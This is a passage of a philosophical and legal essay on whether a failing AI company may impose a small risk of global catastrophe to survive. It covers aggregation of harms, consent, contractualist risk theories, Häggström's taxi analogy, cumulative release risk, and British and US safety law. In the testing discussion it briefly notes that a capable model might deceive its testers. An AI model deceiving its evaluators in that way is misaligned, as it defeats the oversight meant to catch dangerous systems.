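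A 58-year-old machinist in a town with one factory could lose much more. Without his job he may lose his house and never work again. We would admire him for accepting all this to save a stranger, but many of us wouldn't blame him for refusing. His claim probably counts. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that serious injuries deserve priority over most benefits because such injuries prevent people from pursuing almost any aim they might have. A ruined livelihood does something similar, though less completely, while a smaller share portfolio usually doesn't.

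| Loss | If all harms add up (Norcross) | If we only compare people one to one | If only relevant claims add up (Voorhoeve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small part of someone's savings | Counts against a death | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| A job the person can soon replace | Counts | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| A livelihood ruined for good | Counts | Doesn't count | Probably counts |

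One could object that people often keep $10,000 they could give to a charity that saves lives, and few of them feel they have done wrong. If they are right, losses of that size might pass Voorhoeve's test. The usual reply is that a duty to keep giving to charity could leave us with nothing, so there must be a limit to what morality requires. That problem doesn't arise in Voorhoeve's test, where there is one stranger, nobody else can save him, and the duty ends when he is safe.

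A more serious problem for the company is that Voorhoeve discusses only naturally occurring harms and public efforts to relieve them. The machinist may perhaps refuse to ruin himself to save a drowning man, but he may not push a man into the river to keep his job. Releasing a dangerous product is closer to pushing someone in than to failing to save him. So even losses that pass the test should weigh less against the dangers a company creates than against an illness.

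Adding up the staff's losses doesn't excuse the example firm either. Suppose all 5,000 staff lost their livelihoods for good, and each loss was as bad as paraplegia. At the rate in the finger example, a thousand cases to one death, their losses would be about as bad as five deaths, whereas the million-person version of the gamble has 100 expected deaths. Most AI engineers would also find other jobs, so the actual losses would be smaller.

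### Economic goods in war

The ethics of war offers another way to keep money out of the comparison. A war is disproportionate if its destructiveness is excessive compared with the relevant good it does. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka argues that some goods are not relevant. Suppose a country has a just cause for war and is also in a recession that the war would end, as the Second World War ended the Depression. Hurka denies that this economic benefit could make an otherwise disproportionate war acceptable. "Killing cannot be justified by merely economic goods," he writes. He says the same about scientific progress and the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and eager to fight.

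Hurka counts only the goods that are part of a war's just aims. These include aims that would justify a war by themselves, such as stopping an invasion, and further aims that become legitimate once such a reason exists, such as disarming the invader. A recovery from recession is neither, so it doesn't count in a war's favour however large it is, though economic harms do count against the war. If the same reasoning applies to companies, the economic damage from an AI disaster counts against a release, but the money the release saves doesn't count in its favour.

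For Hurka, whether preventing economic damage counts towards justifying a war depends on what would cause the damage. This matters because a failing company could reply that it is trying to prevent a loss, whereas Hurka's country was hoping for a gain. If a recession would come from another country lawfully cutting off its own oil exports, he thinks that preventing it is irrelevant. If Iraq had occupied both Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 1990 and stopped their oil production, he thinks that preventing the economic damage would have counted, because the damage would have come from aggression. Companies usually fail because other people do things they have every right to do, such as asking for their loans back, buying something cheaper or declining to invest more. If a company failed because someone had robbed it, its grievance would be against the thief, not the public.

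Hurka concedes that money can sometimes count against lives, which helps the company. He doubts that an army must spend billions of dollars to save a few enemy civilians, so he lets it count money saved in pursuing a just cause. A company distributing a vaccine during an epidemic might make a similar argument about the cost of a safety measure, but solvency by itself is not a comparable cause.

McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, objects that Hurka's exclusion is too broad. He thinks that if entering the Second World War had hurt some Americans' finances but helped others' much more, the gains could have outweighed the losses, even if the winners never compensated the losers. He agrees that some goods don't weigh against some harms, and suggests that this is mainly a question of justice between the people who gain and the people who suffer. His example compares only financial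 gains and losses, so it doesn't refute Hurka's claim about killing. A company may argue that its survival would save its investors more money than it would cost its rivals, but it can't use those savings to offset deaths.

McMahan also shows that lesser goods can sometimes add up to justify killing. He imagines a government that censors the press, rigs elections and briefly imprisons dissidents. None of these wrongs alone would justify killing the officials responsible, but all of them together might. The wrongs can be added up because the officials are responsible for all of them, whereas the people an AI company endangers aren't responsible for its debts.

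Hurka's exclusion of economic goods should not extend to every risk a business takes. A new bridge may only shorten commutes, and a worker might fall while building it. If economic goods could never count against a risk of death, it would be wrong to build the bridge. Hurka's later essay *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) also gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. That principle applies easily to companies, because it permits the bridge but sets a higher standard for anyone who endangers others. The outright exclusion fits the cases closest to killing for money, such as the machinist who pushes a man into the river.

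### Who agreed to the risk

So far the size of each person's loss has mattered most, but how the person came to face it also matters. Someone who buys shares knows that their price may fall to zero, and accepts that risk because she expects a good return. Anthropic's filing contained pages of warnings for its investors. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 in November and sold them at their record price in early December made a profit of 47%, and had no duty to share it with strangers. It would be unfair for her to keep the profit in good times and have strangers bear part of the risk in bad times.

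The public made no such bargain, since nobody asks the residents of Lagos or Osaka whether they accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster or pays them for running it. Some of them may benefit from the firm's products, but if a rival's product is nearly as good, they gain little from this particular firm's survival. They also can't opt out of the risk, as an investor can by selling her shares.

A person who agrees to a risk still has some claim to help if things go wrong. A rescue team should help a climber who falls, even though he knew he might, but it may not save him by cutting the rope of another climber who had no part in his expedition. An investor's consent is a reason not to protect her by endangering people who never consented, though it still matters if she loses her savings. McMahan lists consent to a risk among the things that can justify harm to a person, and he thinks that benefits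 to someone can make up for harms to the same person. Investors have usually consented to the risk and received a benefit, at least in the form of an expected return.

Employees have accepted the risk of insolvency less fully than investors but more fully than the public. They chose their employer and can leave, and some are paid more because their company is financially shaky. But most have only one job, so they can't spread their risk as an investor can by owning shares in 500 companies. A receptionist also knows less about the company's debts than its bankers do, and may have taken the job because it was the only one nearby. An AI researcher with three other offers has accepted the risk much more fully. The owner of the café across the road from the office accepted it only in the loose sense that anyone who opens a café risks losing nearby customers. If any economic losses deserve to count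 against the danger to the public, they are losses like the receptionist's and the café owner's, which are a tiny part of $2 trillion.

### Small savers and pension funds

Small savers are the hardest case for this argument, because many never chose the company's shares. A hospital may enrol a nurse in a pension scheme that buys shares in every company in a global index. If Anthropic joins the index, she becomes a part-owner without hearing about it. Norcross's point about roads applies to her as well. She hasn't freely chosen the risk of an AI company's failure, just as someone who has to drive to reach a shop or a doctor hasn't freely chosen the risk of a crash.

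Her consent is therefore weak, but her loss is probably small. If the failed company made up 2% of the fund and became worthless, a pension of $30,000 a year would fall to $29,400. If she could save a drowning man by giving up $600 a year, most of us would think she should. The fund spreads its money across thousands of companies so that no single failure does much damage, which also makes it hard for any one company to claim that it must survive for the pensioners' sake.

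Some savers do put nearly everything into one company. Many of Enron's employees held much of their retirement savings in its shares, and some had very little left to retire on when it collapsed. On Voorhoeve's view, their losses were large enough to count, though they had more say over the investment than the nurse does.

An average loss can also hide a few disasters. When a critic objects that public health services treat colds, Voorhoeve replies that a cold sometimes turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and that treating many colds can be an efficient way to prevent the few serious cases. Similarly, if a few retired people lose their homes because their pensions fall in value, their claims count, though the claims of people who merely postpone a holiday still don't. In Oregon in 1990, officials responsible for the state's health programme for the poor outraged the public by ranking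 the capping of teeth above treatment for life-threatening appendicitis, because so many patients could benefit at low cost. A company that added up millions of postponed holidays to justify endangering lives would be making a similar mistake.

Pensioners are also among the people at risk. In the version with 8 billion potential victims, the nurse faces the same 1 in 10,000 chance of death as everyone else, in exchange for $600 a year. She might accept that trade for herself, but she would also be accepting the risk for people who get nothing in return, since most people in the world have no pension fund that owns the company's shares.

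### When economic loss costs lives

A company's best reply is that all this separates money from lives too sharply. People who lose their jobs die earlier on average, and a country that grows poorer can afford fewer hospitals. In *Negligence* (1999), Kenneth Simons imagines two speeding drivers. Amy is rushing her child to hospital. Beatrice is late for a business meeting and reasonably believes that missing it would delay a new health care delivery system, which might lead to several deaths. Anyone who sympathises with Amy should find it hard to dismiss Beatrice just because she is going to a meeting.

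Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, makes a related argument about military spending. Very poor people often die of diseases that are cheap to prevent, so a government that spends money on a war may be giving up the chance to save many lives. Oberman thinks those lives can sometimes count when judging whether the war is proportionate. A company might argue that if money can count against a war in this way, it can also count in favour of keeping a business solvent.

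This reply defeats the claim that economic losses can never be weighed against deaths, but only by replacing the losses with the deaths they cause. If Beatrice's meeting matters because three patients may die, she can count those patients but not the profit on the contract, because her argument doesn't show that profit can outweigh a life. Likewise, the example firm may count the 55 or so deaths that its layoffs might cause at worst, and any deaths that would result from damage to the wider economy. It can't count the $2 trillion unless it can also defend Norcross's view.

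The firm also cannot simply convert dollars into deaths at a fixed rate. Suppose a charity could save one life for every $10,000. A loss of $2 trillion would then equal 200 million deaths, far more than the firm's release could be expected to cause even in the version with 8 billion potential victims. But the shareholders would not have given that $2 trillion to the charity. Oberman's argument concerns money that a government could, and perhaps should, have spent on the poor. A company that applied this reasoning to itself would also have to count the lives it could have saved with the money it spent on computer chips.

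The question is then whether more people would die if the firm failed or if it went ahead. Even at worst, the layoffs would lead to fewer deaths than the release could be expected to cause in either version of the gamble. Hurka's principle about direct harm strengthens the case against the release. A laid-off worker's death usually depends on much else besides the layoff, such as whether anyone hires him and how generous his unemployment benefits are, whereas the firm would have caused his death much more directly if its AI system killed him.

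## How the comparison changes when death is only a risk

Suppose a parcel company's drivers are careful but still kill two pedestrians in an average year. The company could prevent those deaths by closing down. It carries on because deliveries are profitable, and hardly anyone thinks it should stop. Airlines likewise expose people on the ground to a tiny chance of death from a falling aircraft, without asking their permission.

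A flat ban on risking strangers' lives for money would prohibit much of ordinary business. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a right against every such risk would even stop people driving through a town. Requiring everyone's consent is no better, because neighbours could then forbid each other to drive or to heat their houses with coal.

In the version with 8 billion potential victims, the example firm's release gives each person only a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The firm could argue that if a parcel company may impose risks to make a profit, then a firm may impose this one to survive. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what makes the parcel company's risks acceptable.

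### A small risk to each person

Perhaps they are acceptable because the danger to any one pedestrian is so small. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) develops this idea within Scanlon's contractualism, which compares people's complaints one at a time. On Frick's "ex ante" version, we judge each person's complaint by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of death gives her a complaint one thousandth as strong as certain death would.

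In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves every child with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If a healthy life scores 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, a child can expect 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second. Every parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second. Frick concludes that we should choose it too, though we expect about 1,000 children to die, because we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child.

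The parcel company can say something similar if pedestrians gain enough from cheap deliveries. The example firm can't, because no mother in Lagos would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of her child's death so that a foreign company could pay its creditors.

But Frick's way of measuring complaints could still help the firm where people's interests conflict. If the mother has 40 years left to live, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them is equivalent to losing about a day and a half. An employee whose career the liquidation would certainly ruin has a stronger complaint. If we compare people one at a time, his complaint remains the strongest whether the firm endangers one stranger or 8 billion. Rüger mentions that ex ante contractualism could be combined with other principles, and this result is a good reason to do so.

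### The people who would die

Rüger thinks that contractualists should reject the ex ante view altogether. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which would kill the person inside, or at all the others, which would leave those hostages permanently disfigured. On a scale where health is 10, disfigurement would bring them down to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would say you should save her, because nobody else has nearly as much to lose.

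Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that any of the hostages might be in the ordinary one. Each can expect about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make this right, since the person inside dies whether or not we can see who it is. We don't know who the firm's victims would be either, and that shouldn't count in the firm's favour.

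On the rival "ex post" view, we ask who will have the strongest complaint once the outcome has occurred. The risky vaccine is almost certain to kill at least one child, so we should accept the paralysed legs instead. This view protects the unknown victim, but it also seems to imply that the parcel company acts wrongly, since it too will almost certainly kill somebody. The example firm's case remains unclear, because the firm will probably kill nobody.

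In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) discounts a death by how unlikely it is that anyone at all will suffer it. For example, suppose a million people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, either from separate accidents or from a single disaster that kills all of them or none.

| | Separate accidents | One disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death for each person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
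| Chance that somebody dies | Almost certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Most likely number of deaths | About 100 | 0 |
| Largest number with a real chance of occurring | About 150 | 1,000,000 |

Under Otsuka's rule, the complaint against the separate accidents keeps almost its full strength, while the complaint against the disaster is reduced to a ten-thousandth of its full strength. So this rule, which takes unknown victims seriously, counts much more heavily against a hundred scattered deaths than against a possible massacre. Frick's rule discounts both complaints equally. If we compare only individuals, neither rule gives any weight to whether there are a million potential victims or 8 billion.

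*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. On this view, if a finished AI system already has a flaw that will lead to disaster, the 1 in 10,000 figure reflects only its developers' ignorance, and they couldn't use it to discount the public's complaint. But a disaster might also depend on what users later do with the system. If that is still undetermined at release, as it may be, some of the risk is objective and the developers could discount the complaint for it.

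So the number of people at risk has to matter at some point. Voorhoeve's rule, which adds up only claims strong enough to be relevant, doesn't guarantee this. If we first discount each person's claim for the improbability of death, it shrinks to a day and a half of life and may be too weak to count against a ruined livelihood. We would then ignore 8 billion claims that together amount to 800,000 expected deaths. Anyone who wants to add up relevant claims should therefore judge their relevance by the harm people might suffer, and allow for its improbability afterwards.

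### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson offers a different explanation of why we tolerate the parcel company. He starts from a right not to have other people expose us to danger, and asks when that right may be overridden. He rejects the usual answer, that the total benefits must exceed the total risks, because a factory could then endanger its neighbours to benefit distant customers. But he can't require every risk to benefit the person who bears it, since a stranger's drive to work endangers me without benefiting me.

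Hansson's solution is to look at the whole arrangement of risks and benefits. Strangers may drive near me, and I may drive near them. I live beside a factory whose products I never buy, while some of its customers live beside factories that supply me. On Hansson's rule, a person may be put at risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Without the requirement of equity, a privileged class could leave all the dangerous work to people who were barely better off than they would be outside society.

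Pedestrians receive parcels and often drive, so the parcel company probably passes the test. To test the example firm, we can compare a society that lets failing companies endanger everyone with one that doesn't. The mother in Lagos is in more danger in the first society, and all she gets in return is the survival of a few companies whose products she could mostly buy elsewhere. Even if she owned a company herself, she would lose more from others having permission to endanger the world than she would gain from having it too.

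Hansson's rule would permit almost any risk if the firm could count AI development as a whole, or the modern economy, as the relevant system. The firm might argue that most people are better off with that system than without it, but a pickpocket could equally argue that his victims benefit from the economy. Hansson concedes that his rule needs more detail. We need to ask whether this particular risk helps to make the system worth having, and a risk that mainly protects one company's investors doesn't.

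Fairness can favour spreading a danger across many people. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Releasing the gas leads to ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to sacrifice the repairman. The example firm also exposes many people to a small risk each, but if it didn't, nobody would face anything like a 90% chance of death.

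### One disaster or many accidents

We often take less care over a possible disaster than over frequent accidents with the same number of expected deaths. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones*, explain the difference using the example of a firm that may or may not prevent an explosion. Most likely no one will die whatever the firm does, but the explosion could kill everyone nearby. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, mentions two causes of this neglect in its summary of the article: low probabilities are hard to estimate, and people can have rational incentives to play them down. For example, a manager who ignores a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk will almost certainly retire before anything goes wrong.

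The firm could argue that an expected death in a disaster deserves less weight, because the disaster probably won't happen. Hansson offers some support for this. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year, so minimising the average is a reliable way to save lives. But suppose we must choose once between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow the average here, since we can't know from it which choice will kill fewer people. The outcomes of other decisions also couldn't offset a nuclear war, however many decisions we made.

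This is a reason to doubt that 800,000 is exactly the right number for the example firm, but it doesn't show that the right number is smaller, and several features of mass death suggest that it should be larger. After an ordinary accident, the parcel company can pay the victim's family, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often regard compensation as part of what justifies such activities. A firm couldn't pay enough to compensate for a million deaths, and if it killed everybody, nobody would be left to receive compensation.

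Insurance fails for a similar reason. An insurer can cover thousands of vans because they don't all crash on the same day, so premiums from drivers who don't crash pay for the accidents of those who do. When one event hits every policyholder, the insurer goes bankrupt just when they need it. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* applies the same logic to countries. A government can pool ordinary health risks and treat them as averages, but it will be willing to pay more per unit of health to protect against a danger too large to pool. On that reasoning, it makes sense to spend more to prevent an expected death from a global disaster than one on the roads.

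Some researchers want to use insurance to restrain dangerous work anyway. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* describes a proposal to make laboratories buy liability insurance for experiments that could cause catastrophic accidents. The premium would make a laboratory pay for some of the danger before any accident. But an insurer has to price the risk, and the article concedes that no process can fully remove the uncertainty.

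People also can't escape a global risk by moving house, as the neighbours of a chemical plant might. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied the wreckage of earlier crashes, but no one would be left to study a disaster that killed everyone.

### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies the ethics of risk to AI developers. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, since the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car.

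Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. Both men could bring about something good at the risk of something far worse. Häggström sees three differences, all of which he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The AI decision involves much larger benefits, but also 8 billion lives instead of four. And the driver at least asks his passengers first.

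He seems right about the unknown probability and the lack of consent. His point about the larger stakes is less clear, because a release could benefit as many people as it endangers. If it saved everyone on Earth an hour, each person would gain twelve times as much as a passenger in the taxi. An hour is still far too little to justify a 1% chance of death, which shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by almost five months on average. At 1 in 10,000 the average loss is only about a day and a half, and a very useful product might be worth that. But if rivals sell something nearly as good, only the small difference between the products counts in favour of the example firm's release.

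Häggström wouldn't object to a 1 in 10³⁰ probability of catastrophe, since even crossing the street might start a chain of events that ends in disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. But a one-in-a-million chance already means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers an awful lot for a single product.

He gives that figure great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a very small probability by an enormous loss. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite happiness was worth any earthly sacrifice. By similar reasoning, a stranger could get you to hand over your wallet by threatening a large enough catastrophe, however little you believed him. These doubts are much weaker when the probability is 1 in 10,000, since people wear seat belts and buy insurance against dangers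 about that likely.

Some philosophers would also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. With an estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 10 billion expected lives lost. Häggström has some sympathy for this view but thinks it unnecessary, since a danger to everyone now alive is reason enough for concern.

### A limit that many releases break

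Häggström uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI. The term comes from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 essay by Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson wrote that his own figure "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, 200 times as many as in the worse version of the example firm's gamble.

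Häggström presents Aaronson's figure as a limit on the risk from continued AI development, and attributes it partly to the hope that AI will save us from other dangers. But Aaronson defined it more narrowly, as the risk he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A person might accept a 2% risk for that and still refuse a 0.01% risk to keep one company solvent.

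Another problem with applying such a figure to each release is that the risk accumulates. If each release has a 2% chance of ending the human race, we have a 98% chance of surviving one and a 96% chance of surviving two. The chance of surviving 35 is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so extinction is slightly more likely than not. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it may presumably take the same risk with the next, and so may its competitors.

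The example firm's risk accumulates much more slowly. It would take about 200 releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, to reach a combined risk of 2%. But if ten companies each made five such releases a year, their combined risk would reach that level in four years.

This arithmetic assumes that the releases are independent, which they may not be. If the 2% mostly reflected doubt about whether one type of AI is dangerous at all, a few safe releases would be some evidence that it isn't, and the total risk would grow more slowly. The total would grow faster if each new model were more capable and more dangerous than the last. In either case, the company can't treat its own release as the only one.

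Moral philosophers who hold that some acts, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do face a similar problem. Any conviction might be mistaken, so a ban on every risk of punishing the innocent would close the criminal courts. A ban that applied only when we were certain of someone's innocence would protect hardly anyone. One apparent solution is to choose a threshold between these extremes and allow the act when the risk falls below it.

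Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a difficulty for this approach. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he means to kill them or is innocent. Suppose we may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. Now imagine two such skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 4% chance of innocence. We may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%, so it seems we may not shoot both. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that if each act is permissible whether or not we do the other, doing both should be permissible too.

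The difficulty is worse with AI because the releases come from several companies, and each can truthfully say that its own model was below the limit. A company could also divide up the risk from a single release. If it ignores any danger below 1 in 50,000, it can describe a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster as ten separate scenarios of 1 in 100,000 and ignore them all.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends probability thresholds and tries to show that they needn't be arbitrary, though it seems odd that an act could be acceptable with a 27% chance of breaking a promise and forbidden at 28%. Tarsney derives a limit from a principle of rational choice, and in the simplest cases it is 50%. That may be reasonable for someone who can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. But nobody would let a company take a 49% chance of causing mass death, so in such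 cases the duty must be to avoid creating the danger, not just to avoid killing.

Limits on each individual's risk can also allow a release with many expected deaths. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. If the example firm's disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000, the top of that range. If it would instead kill a million people at random from around the world, each person's risk would be only 1 in 80 million. The release would then meet all of these limits, even though the expected number of deaths would be 100.

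A better approach would be to limit the total risk from all developers and make them share that allowance. Each company would then have to explain why its release deserved a share. A failing company's wish to stay in business would be a weak reason, since a rival might offer the public more benefit for the same risk.

### When nobody knows the probability

The firm in the example knows that its risk is exactly 1 in 10,000, but a real developer would have only an estimate. Hansson stresses that a sensible listener must allow for the chance that the experts are wrong. Suppose engineers put the risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected deaths rise from 800,000 to almost 9 million.

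Hansson uses the example of a revolver to explain why the stakes affect how sure we need to be. After checking the chambers, I may say I know it is empty. If someone then points it at my head and asks whether he may pull the trigger, I will still say no. The evidence is the same, but a mistake would now matter much more.

Scientists normally expect whoever claims a new effect to prove it, which keeps unreliable findings out of textbooks. Hansson thinks it would be irrational, and perhaps immoral, to apply that standard to public safety and ignore every warning short of full proof. Häggström wants AI developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. This seems fair, because developers know the most about their systems and expect to profit from them. If they delay a product that turns out to be safe, they can release it later, though a failing company may go bankrupt first.

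Developers would find it hard to meet this burden by testing alone. Even for an ordinary machine, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. Häggström adds that developers can't test every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers. Testing is also risky, because staff must use the model before they know whether it is safe.

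Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he ranks the evidence a developer might give that a system is safe, from mathematical proof, which he considers impossible for AI risks, down to "vibes", a mere feeling that it is safe. He would want independent reviewers to check the developer's argument. He would also want the benefits to exceed the risks by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, in case the calculations were wrong. He thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high.

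People can still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Saunders could accept the decision to go ahead because he believes calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström is less comfortable with the decision and notes that the physicists' report called the danger very unlikely but still recommended further work.

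Aaronson warns that demanding too much proof can also be dangerous. In his view, activists in the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power so expensive with safety requirements that countries burned more fossil fuel, which contributed to climate change. This is a good reason to count the harm of delay when deciding how much evidence to require. But the harm relevant to the example firm's plea is its own liquidation, and without a credible estimate of the danger, nobody can say that liquidation would be worse.

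A company close to insolvency is also badly placed to produce that estimate, because it is short of the time and money it would need for tests and outside reviewers. Most boards facing liquidation also have a great deal of money or power at stake, and Saunders would not leave such a decision only to people in that position.

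## How regulators and courts have weighed a firm's survival against public danger

In most industries, regulators and courts have the final say on how much danger a failing company may expose the public to. For more than seventy years, the owners of mines, mills and steelworks have told them that a safety measure would ruin the business. These disputes were usually about how much an owner had to spend, how quickly, and whether the plant could stay open in the meantime. Few involved the criminal plea of necessity, but deciding them still meant weighing a business and its jobs against people's health and lives.

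### What a British employer must spend

In 1949 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a miner called Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the state-owned body that ran Britain's pits. Mine owners had to make their roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and the Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. The court ruled against the Board, which only had to compare the danger on a particular road with the cost of making that road safe.

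Lord Justice Asquith said in his judgment that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the risk in place only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, so that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, bases its guidance on this judgment.

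Suppose a guard for a machine costs £30,000 and would prevent injuries that HSE values at £20,000. The guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a British employer would almost certainly have to buy it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. The multiple at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate is called the "disproportion factor". If the factor were 3, the employer would have to pay up to £60,000 for the guard.

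HSE has never published a formula for the factor, but says it should rise with the risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, suggested a factor of at least 1 or 2 for risks almost low enough to ignore and at least 10 for risks almost too high to allow. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously not be.

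HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a case in which an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Engineers put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. HSE calculates the benefit of removing the danger by multiplying the number of casualties by the official value of preventing each one, and then by the 1 in 4,000 chance.

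| Casualties | Value of preventing one (2003 prices) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks the owner is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times the value of the harm prevented, or about £93,000. This is surprisingly little for a plant that could kill 20 people. British law weights the comparison in favour of safety, but an owner can still justify spending little on a grave danger by showing that it is very improbable.

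He would also have to show that his probability estimate was reliable. HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a measure that only narrowly fails the test may still be reasonably practicable. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 10,000 a year, the £93,000 would become £930,000.

### Why the owner's poverty doesn't count

HSE states that an individual firm's ability to afford a measure "is not a legitimate factor in the assessment of its costs", and neither is the financial viability of a particular project. If an £80,000 valve would remove the danger at one of these chemical plants, a family firm that can barely pay its staff has to buy it, just as a rich multinational would, even if the expense bankrupts the family firm.

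HSE does not excuse a firm for lacking money, because it must treat competitors alike. If it excused a family firm on those grounds, a multinational would be competing against a company that saved money by endangering its neighbours. Owners would also have a reason to keep their most dangerous plants in companies with very little money, which is the judgment-proof problem.

The owner can therefore count the £80,000, but not the bankruptcy it would cause. The cost of a measure can include installation, maintenance, slower production, and the business lost if a plant has to shut down solely to fit it. The owner must deduct any savings from the measure and can count only actual losses. If an oil company stops pumping for a month to repair a platform, the oil is still in the ground, so the company can't count it as lost production.

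HSE also tells inspectors to count only costs that fall on the firm. Under that wording, a company couldn't include its employees' lost wages or the losses of shops in the town. Its plea could therefore include neither the special harm of insolvency nor most of the social loss.

For a company like the example firm, the safety measure is withholding the product entirely. The cost of that measure includes the lost revenue, which could be enormous. But a rich company could claim the same cost, so being close to liquidation does not strengthen the example firm's case.

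HSE's guidance makes one concession to a firm whose whole business is at stake. If a company couldn't achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business" without a particular design, HSE says it could not block the business by rejecting that design. It could only ask how to make the design as safe as was reasonably practicable. An AI developer might say that releasing ever more capable models is the essence of its business. But HSE expects such situations to be rare, since there are usually several ways to run a business. It also says that a cost-benefit analysis can never justify an intolerable risk, so an owner can't defend a business that poses one by showing how profitable it is.

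HSE says that judgments about gross disproportion should give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. This is the opposite of Otsuka's rule, under which a risk that many people will die together counts for less than scattered deaths. HSE admits that it has no guidance from the courts on whether employers must take this aversion into account, so this part of its policy has less legal authority than the rest.

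### American law and the survival of an industry

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Congress added that phrase after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original wording could close every business in the country. The courts then had to decide whose survival the phrase protected.

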